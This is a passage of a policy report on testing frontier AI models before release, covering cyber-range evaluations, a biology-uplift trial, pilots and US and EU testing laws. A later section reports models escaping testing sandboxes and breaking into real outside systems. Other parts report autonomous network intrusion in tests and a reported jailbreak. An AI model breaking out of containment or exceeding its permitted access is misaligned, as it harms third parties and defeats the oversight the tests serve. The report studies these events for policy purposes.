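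Testers also need enough time. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, four days after the British tests ended. The older GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours to complete UK AISI's test, so only two such runs would fit back to back in four days, although testers can run several copies at once. The voluntary US scheme's 30-day access window leaves more time to deal with a surprise.

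Next, the testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. They give it suitable tools, plenty of computing power and many attempts. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. According to the AI Security Institute, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a single attempt would have had a 70 percent chance of failing, but the chance of all ten failing would have been only about 3 percent. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, and weaker still if the model detects that it is being tested.

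Testers can measure single skills or a whole attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from an outside evaluator, includes challenges on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate | GPT-6 Astra's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

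Scores on single skills can also mislead, because a real attack links many steps. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete. If a model could not recover from errors, it would finish 19 percent of its attempts if it got each step right 95 percent of the time, and 72 percent if it got each step right 99 percent of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that usually does. Counting the steps a model reaches gives some warning of this change, and Mythos Preview reached an average of 22.

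Testers then switch the safeguards on and try to get around them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. OpenAI also refuses more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky and monitors those accounts more widely. The refusal rate doesn't measure how well these precautions work.

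Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. If it set the threshold afterward, a company that had spent heavily on a model would be tempted to dismiss a worrying score. Some results are inconclusive. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that early evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. The cautious course is to treat such a model as Critical until better tests show otherwise.

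The developer can then release the model, fix it or hold it back. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and released it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. If a developer fixes a fault before release, the testers should repeat the earlier steps, because retraining can change behaviour they have already checked.

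### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the network for the November test. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. In earlier tests, UK AISI had left a weak route for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger defences and no planted route.

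Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate, management and research work. The model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. The testers gave it no other instructions.

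| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate under the same conditions is at least about 78 percent.

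Those conditions differed from an attack on a real company in several ways:

| Condition | Likely effect on the model's task |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than with the public version |
| No security staff watched the network or responded | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Easier |
| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward | Probably easier |
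| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but less to search |
| The model had no internet access or human helper | Probably harder |

UK AISI also made a setup error. It meant the model to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let the model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and use them to reach protected services directly. In effect, the test began after an attacker had already gained a foothold. The result is good evidence that the models can get from a foothold to full control, but much weaker evidence that they can get the foothold. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. Nobody could have spotted this error from a score of 12 out of 12, which is a strong reason for testers to publish their methods as well as their scores.

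The test shows that the model has this ability and that using it is cheap. At the median price, an attacker with an unprotected copy of the model could make 100 attempts for about $17,000. UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a larger budget might improve them. But the test cannot show how many companies will suffer such an attack, because that also depends on how well the safeguards hold, who gets around them and whether defenders notice in time.

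### 153 beginners in a biology laboratory

UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This may matter more for biological weapons, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to compare treatments.

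Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Comparing the two groups shows how much the models helped.

Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

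Four people with the models (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) who had only the internet. Chance could easily account for the difference. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial was less decisive than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. Given the actual rates, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. So the trial could easily have missed an effect that a security official would care about.

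The researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These analyses suggest that the models helped modestly, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

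The most useful finding may be that beginners struggled to get usable help with lab work from leading models, even though these models had outscored experts on some written biology tests. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The results don't show that the models of 2026 are safe, because the trial ended in August 2025 and models have improved greatly since. A trained biologist might also get much more help from a model than a beginner would. On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real project, since participants had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or combine the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

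A regulator could not run a trial like this before every release, because the laboratory work took eight weeks and the paper appeared six months later. But it could run one every year or so and use the results to interpret quicker tests. If a new model scored far above the ones in the last trial, the regulator would know it needed another trial.

### Letting trusted users go first

Laboratory tests cannot show how a model will fit into an organisation's daily work. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre accept in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that a model that scores highly on benchmarks will not necessarily find and fix real flaws. They held weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to search the government's public code for unknown vulnerabilities.

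A developer can give trusted users access first and learn from their work. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let selected organisations use it for cyber defence. Under a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak, approved security users get a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, and OpenAI continues to monitor its use.

An early-access pilot gives defenders a head start. It can also show how many of the flaws a model reports are real, how long staff take to fix them, and whether the model's mistakes create new flaws. A bank might find that the model reports 500 flaws in a week while the bank's engineers can repair only 20. Releasing the model more widely would then help attackers before it helped the bank.

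However, a trial without incidents among trusted users is little evidence that the safeguards will hold against criminals. A hospital's security team, for example, has no reason to spend weeks trying to trick the model into attacking someone else. Red teams still have to test whether the safeguards withstand such attempts.

### Sandboxes and tests on real people

Some pilots run in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The EU AI Act requires every member country to set up at least one sandbox for AI, alone or with other countries. The company and the regulator agree on a plan. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines for breaking the Act during the trial, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

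The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The provider must submit a plan to the authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. People generally must give informed consent before taking part, and they can withdraw at any time.

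The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is a sensible test of whether a pilot is acceptable. For example, an employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected, but nobody can undo the harm to a patient who waited too long for a doctor.

### Acne treatment in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI make medical decisions. Under a state agreement that relaxes certain rules for one company, Nolla Health's software can write first prescriptions for acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

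| Patients | What a physician does | When a physician could catch a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Before it reaches the patient |
| Up to 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them | Probably within a day or so |
| After that | Reviews a sample every week | Within about a week, if it is in the sample |

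The pilot covers only adults and treatments applied to the skin, and it excludes severe acne. The software can only choose from treatments that people approved in advance. These limits keep the likely harm small, so it is reasonable to loosen the checks fairly quickly.

The rule of three shows how much the first two stages can prove. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 patients, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. A 0.6 percent limit may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill someone at the wrong dose, so a pilot of such a drug would need many more patients in the early stages.

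Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its software's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians might disagree with three or four of the first 100 prescriptions, and many of those disagreements would be harmless differences of opinion. Before the first patient signs up, the people running a pilot therefore need to define what counts as a serious mistake and decide how many would stop the pilot.

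The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months. It bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm and states that Utah does not endorse the product. Utah can waive only its own rules. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the software might count as a medical device, which could require federal permission.

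In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to handle prescription renewals for about 190 common medicines. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures for the pilot's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72, and the first physician agreed with about 66 of those. For the other six or so, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In about two cases, neither physician approved the renewal. The AI passed the remaining 28 requests to a physician without recommending renewal, and the physicians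 thought it had been too cautious in about nine of those.

These numbers are encouraging but limited. A renewal counted as correct if either of two doctors approved it, which is a generous standard. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they might not have noticed if the AI had failed to ask about an important symptom. The figures also don't show whether patients became healthier. Doctronic's founders say easier renewals could prevent deaths, but testing that claim would require comparing these patients with similar ones who renewed in the usual way. The state has started an independent review.

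On April 20, 2026, Utah's medical board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board complained that it had learned of the programme only after launch. Utah kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla consulted the board before launching.

### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

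Utah's stages resemble those of a drug trial, in which researchers give a new medicine to more people as evidence of its safety grows. The group sizes below are typical for drug trials, though they vary widely.

| Drug testing | Typical number of people | Main question | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | None | Is it safe enough to try on people? | Capability and safeguard tests |
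| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? | A few users, with a person checking every output |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | More users, with checks afterwards |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | A randomised comparison, which AI pilots often lack |
| Phase 4 | Everyone who takes it | Are there rare side effects? | Monitoring after release |

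Phase 3 is the most useful part for AI pilots to copy because it includes a comparison group. Without one, Doctronic can show that doctors mostly agree with its software, but not that patients are better off. Hong and colleagues had a comparison group. Otherwise, they might have credited the models with successes that people could have achieved using YouTube.

Pilots differ from drug trials in other ways too. A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the earlier results might no longer apply, and it would be wise to check every prescription again for a while. Drug trials also mainly endanger people who agreed to take part. If a user in a pilot uses a model to attack a power company, the harm falls on customers who never agreed to the pilot. A pilot is therefore a poor way to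 find out whether a model can cause a disaster, and laboratory tests should determine that before a pilot begins.

Pilots are better than laboratory tests for learning how people use a tool. A laboratory test of a triage tool can show how often it ranks patients correctly, but not whether tired nurses stop checking its rankings after a month. A pilot can show this, as well as which patients give up halfway through and whether the tool saves doctors time but creates even more work for someone else.

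### Why a pilot suits a hosted model

Pilots depend on the developer being able to see what happens and change course. When a company hosts a model, it can admit 100 users, read the logs it has permission to read, and wait before admitting more. It can also quickly tighten the safeguards for everyone. OpenAI's stricter limits for risky accounts work only because requests to the model pass through OpenAI's systems.

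The developer of an open-weight model gets none of this once it has published the weights. A hosted pilot before publication would still be worth running, because it would reveal ordinary faults and show how customers use the model. But pilot users could not fine-tune away the safeguards, as anyone could after downloading the weights, so a successful pilot is not enough to justify publishing the weights. Testers would also have to remove the safeguards themselves, fine-tune the model as an attacker might, and measure what it could do. If the result were too dangerous, the developer could still offer the model as a hosted service and keep the weights private.

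## What testing do governments require today, and has voluntary testing been enough?

Whether a developer has to test its model for dangers depends on where it does business. The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models. California requires them to publish an account of their testing, and New York and Illinois will soon have similar laws. China registers public chatbots only after officials are satisfied with their answers. The US federal government has no testing law and relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

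### Laws on testing and disclosure

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). The article doesn't specify when to test, but under the Act's preamble, evaluations should take place "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The duties began on August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission had no power to fine developers for noncompliance during the first year.

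The Act does not explain how much testing is enough. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to comply, is more specific. A developer that signs must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, test the model, and release it only if the results fall within those limits. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model.

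The Code also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Most large Western developers signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to show the Commission in some other way that it obeys the Act.

Developers do not need EU approval before putting a model on sale. But the AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on the model, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. No American law described here gives officials that much power over a model.

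California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which many other rules don't cover.

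The law sets no minimum standard for the tests. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, so a company that promises little and keeps its promise will probably avoid a penalty. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication partly counters this, because researchers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks.

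New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's first version would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's, and the final version does not include the ban. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers.

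Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster describes this requirement as a first among the states. An annual audit is still different from a test of each model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an annual audit could easily come after both decisions.

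| Law | Developers covered | Duty before or at release | Who checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, including by red teaming | The developer, outside evaluators under the Code, and the AI Office if it chooses | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Those above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a summary of risk assessments | The developer; the attorney general can sue | January 2026 |
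| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework | The developer, overseen by a new state office | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | January 2027 |

Deadlines for reporting accidents vary too. Signatories of the EU's Code have two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

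A hypothetical case shows how much the penalties differ. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations after spending one afternoon testing whether it could help make a biological weapon. The Commission could argue that this testing falls short of the state of the art and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million. California could penalize the company only if it had promised more testing or lied about what it did, and the penalty would be at most $1 million. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

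California has also started preparing for better checks. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These measures matter because an audit requirement is worth little if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

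### Promises before 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that people inside and outside the companies would test their models before release. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers also agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this early access.

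The record improved after August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). By the end of that year the American and British institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But in March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and did not publish a safety report until weeks later.

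Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average company earned 53 percent of the available points, and OpenAI earned the most, at 83 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a low score may mean that a company didn't disclose its security measures, not that it had none. Even so, voluntary commitments are hard to rely on when outsiders can't check whether companies keep them.

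Voluntary testing was an established practice in the United States by May 2026, when NIST announced more CAISI agreements. But no American law required developers to give the government access to their models, and they could stop at any time.

### An order with a 30-day window

The White House wanted something more formal. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

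Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It applies to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes the classified threshold. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The public might wait longer than 30 days, since these partners get early access first.

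*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions of the order. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. A longer window matters mainly because it leaves time to fix a fault and test the fix, and two weeks would leave very little time for that.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use the section to gradually turn the voluntary scheme into a licence, and developers can refuse to take part. The president may not have had the power to impose such a requirement anyway. The consultancy EY considers that compulsory clearance would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government is the customer.

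The order does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming. The government could ask the developer to wait or warn the trusted partners, and another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The scheme also does not cover dangers other than hacking, such as biological weapons.

### The directive of June 12

Ten days after the order, the government showed it could still intervene forcefully. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive following a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already released. Anthropic suspended access. The government later reversed its decision, and Fable 5 became available again.

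Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries, so they are a clumsy way to deal with a faulty safeguard. Anthropic's customers lost a product because of a decision whose standard nobody had published. Under a testing law, a developer would normally know in advance which tests its model has to pass and how to appeal. More testing might not have caught the jailbreak, though, since a red team can miss a prompt that a user finds a week later.

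Five Democratic senators complained about the government's "unpredictable approach" in a letter that cited the directive, Fortune (2026) reported. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls the responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "haphazard". The sequence is hard to defend as policy, even though one would expect complaints from the president's political opponents. Within ten days, the administration promised not to require permission to release a model and then used another power to take one off the market.

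On August 3 the administration announced that it had finished the order's framework on time, but it did not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. According to Fortune, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, and a White House official told Politico that "many more" companies were involved.

Because the scheme's rules were secret, a small developer that was not consulted could not tell what it was being asked to volunteer for, and the public could not judge whether the companies' edits had made the tests weaker or just more practical. There was good reason to consult developers, who know what testers can do with a model in 30 days, and there may be good reasons to keep the cyber benchmark secret, but neither explains why the rules had to be secret too.

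### Break-ins during the tests

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a testing sandbox and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to the AI policy newsletter The Framework (2026). A sandbox is a sealed computing environment meant to let testers observe a model's attacks without endangering anyone.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached a real company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed more cases that month of models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission. The targets in OpenAI's cases included American and Australian government websites.

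These incidents are strong evidence that the models could do real damage, because the models damaged real systems, not a fictional company's network. But the incidents happened while developers were testing the models, so a law that merely required a test before release would not have prevented them. It might even have caused a few more if it led more companies to run hacking tests in poorly contained sandboxes. Rules for testing therefore have to cover how testers contain the model.

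California's reporting duty probably would not have covered most of the break-ins either. As enacted, SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that gets from a hacking exercise into a company's servers without hurting anyone might meet neither condition. The public learned about these cases largely because the companies chose to disclose them, which counts in favour of the voluntary system, but the number of cases they did not disclose is unknown.

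The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that the warnings came months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but those who set the release dates overruled them.

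### A month of voluntary restraint

The best evidence that companies can restrain themselves also came in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run two of their main competitors, endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment.

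On September 25, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Three days later, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of safety concerns. No law required either step, and both presumably cost the company money. This is evidence against the claim that developers will always choose the release date over safety.

OpenAI acted after weeks of terrible publicity about the break-ins, so the case doesn't show what a company would do about a danger that only its own staff knew of. It is also a single decision by one company, and two of the four leading developers made no commitment to slow down.

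Voluntary restraint also had a legal problem. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may fail, but competitors who agree to delay their products take a legal risk. They would largely avoid it if a law made them all wait, because each would then be following a government requirement.

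### September 29

On the last Tuesday of September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal controls, a dedicated oversight team, independent external auditors, and an independent committee that reviews the auditors' findings. None of these is a government test, and a company that skips one risks embarrassment but not a fine.

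The accord still has some value. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code, accepted outside auditors. The text also leaves room for legislation, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

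Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass a compulsory scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call, the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

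| | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | No | No | Yes |
| Who examines the model or company? | The federal government | Auditors and a committee | The AI Safety Board |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days, before trusted partners get the model | Not a release rule | At least 45 days |
| Dangers covered | Hacking | Safety in general | Safety and security |
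| What happened in 2026 | Signed in June; framework finished in August but not published | Signed in September | Blocked in the Senate in September |

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The result therefore doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Cruz said that he shared the concern about safety and was working on his own bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He complained that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

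Some of this is fair, since the bill had no number yet. Passing it by unanimous consent would also have meant no amendments and hardly any debate on a new regulator with power over the country's most valuable industry. But the alternative was also moving slowly. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

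The division was not strictly by party. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a newspaper article that day calling for mandatory testing before deployment. Warner himself had already proposed a different version, the Secure AI Act, which would have given the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before its sale, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Other proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act, differ mainly in who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails.

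### The case for keeping it voluntary

The administration's main reason is the race with China. When Trump postponed the order in May, he said he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The signed order opens by attributing America's position to its refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

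How much a test would slow the country down depends on whether the developer keeps working during it. A company that finishes four models a year and must stop all work for 30 days after each one would lose a third of the year. If its researchers work on the next model while testers examine the last one, each release arrives 30 days later, but the delays do not accumulate. This is much closer to how these companies work. A 30-day delay would not erase a lead of several months, though it might erase a lead of several weeks.

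Another argument is that releasing models quickly can improve security. The order promises that the "best and most secure technology" will reach defenders rapidly. A hospital with an old network would rather have a model that finds its flaws today than wait 45 days for it, especially if a foreign competitor's model is already helping attackers. This is a serious argument against a long wait for everyone, but a weaker one against testing that gives selected defenders early access, as the order's own scheme does.

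Politicians also disagree about whether AI companies can be trusted to regulate themselves. When a reporter asked Trump why technology leaders should do so, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued the opposite, asking whether companies approaching the biggest stock market flotations in history would hold themselves back or maximise the value of their shares. Altman offered some evidence that they might hold back when he said that OpenAI would delay its flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who like new products too.

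The trust argument overlooks the commercial advantage that a voluntary scheme gives to any developer that ignores it, whatever that developer's character. Suppose five companies accept a 30-day test and a sixth releases its model immediately. The sixth gains a month of customers, and the government learns nothing about the model whose developer was least willing to show it. If all six are willing to be tested, making the test compulsory adds almost nothing to their work beyond paperwork.

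### How well voluntary testing worked

Voluntary testing has found dangerous abilities. British officials learned how well GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a hardened network only because OpenAI cooperated. Governments also set up voluntary testing quickly. The US order produced a finished framework in two months, while the EU could not fine a frontier developer until more than five years after its first proposal.

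Voluntary testing was much worse at turning results into decisions. After the British tests, the testers could only advise OpenAI, which alone decided whether to release GPT-6.2 Astra and with what safeguards. The decision may have been right, but OpenAI had made the model, judged the evidence and stood to profit from the release.

The events of 2026 did not all point to the same remedy:

| What happened | What voluntary testing contributed | Would a compulsory test before release have helped? |
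|---|---|---|
| A user reportedly defeated Fable 5's safeguards | It did not prevent the jailbreak | Perhaps, if testers had found the same weakness |
| Models broke out of hacking tests | The tests were where the break-ins began | Only with rules for containing the models |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | The company acted on its own concerns | Not in this case |
| OpenAI reportedly overruled staff who warned about testing | Schedules came before oversight | Probably, if an outsider had to see the results |
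| The August framework stayed secret | Outsiders could not judge the tests | Yes, if the law required public rules |

The reported dispute inside OpenAI is the strongest argument in the table for mandatory testing. Employees who want more time are much more likely to get it if they can cite a legal deadline rather than only a company policy that executives are free to change. This case also has the least public evidence, because it rests on one newspaper's reporting.

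Voluntary testing has been useful but not enough. It gave governments information they would otherwise have lacked, mostly about the companies that were already most willing to share it. But those companies still decided when they had tested enough, and the government had no ordinary way to respond to a bad result, so when officials wanted to stop a model in June, they had to use a power designed for exports.

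## Why is mandatory testing before release called the minimum?

People who disagree about how tightly to regulate frontier models often agree that the law should at least require testing before release. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make testing compulsory (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding safety standards and independent evaluations, which they called "the minimum threshold" for a federal law.

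The case for a testing minimum depends on five claims:

1. A government cannot fit a rule to a model's risk until someone has measured that risk.
2. Some releases cannot be undone, so the measurement has to come first.
3. The threat of lawsuits deters too little, because a disaster could cost more than the developer can pay.
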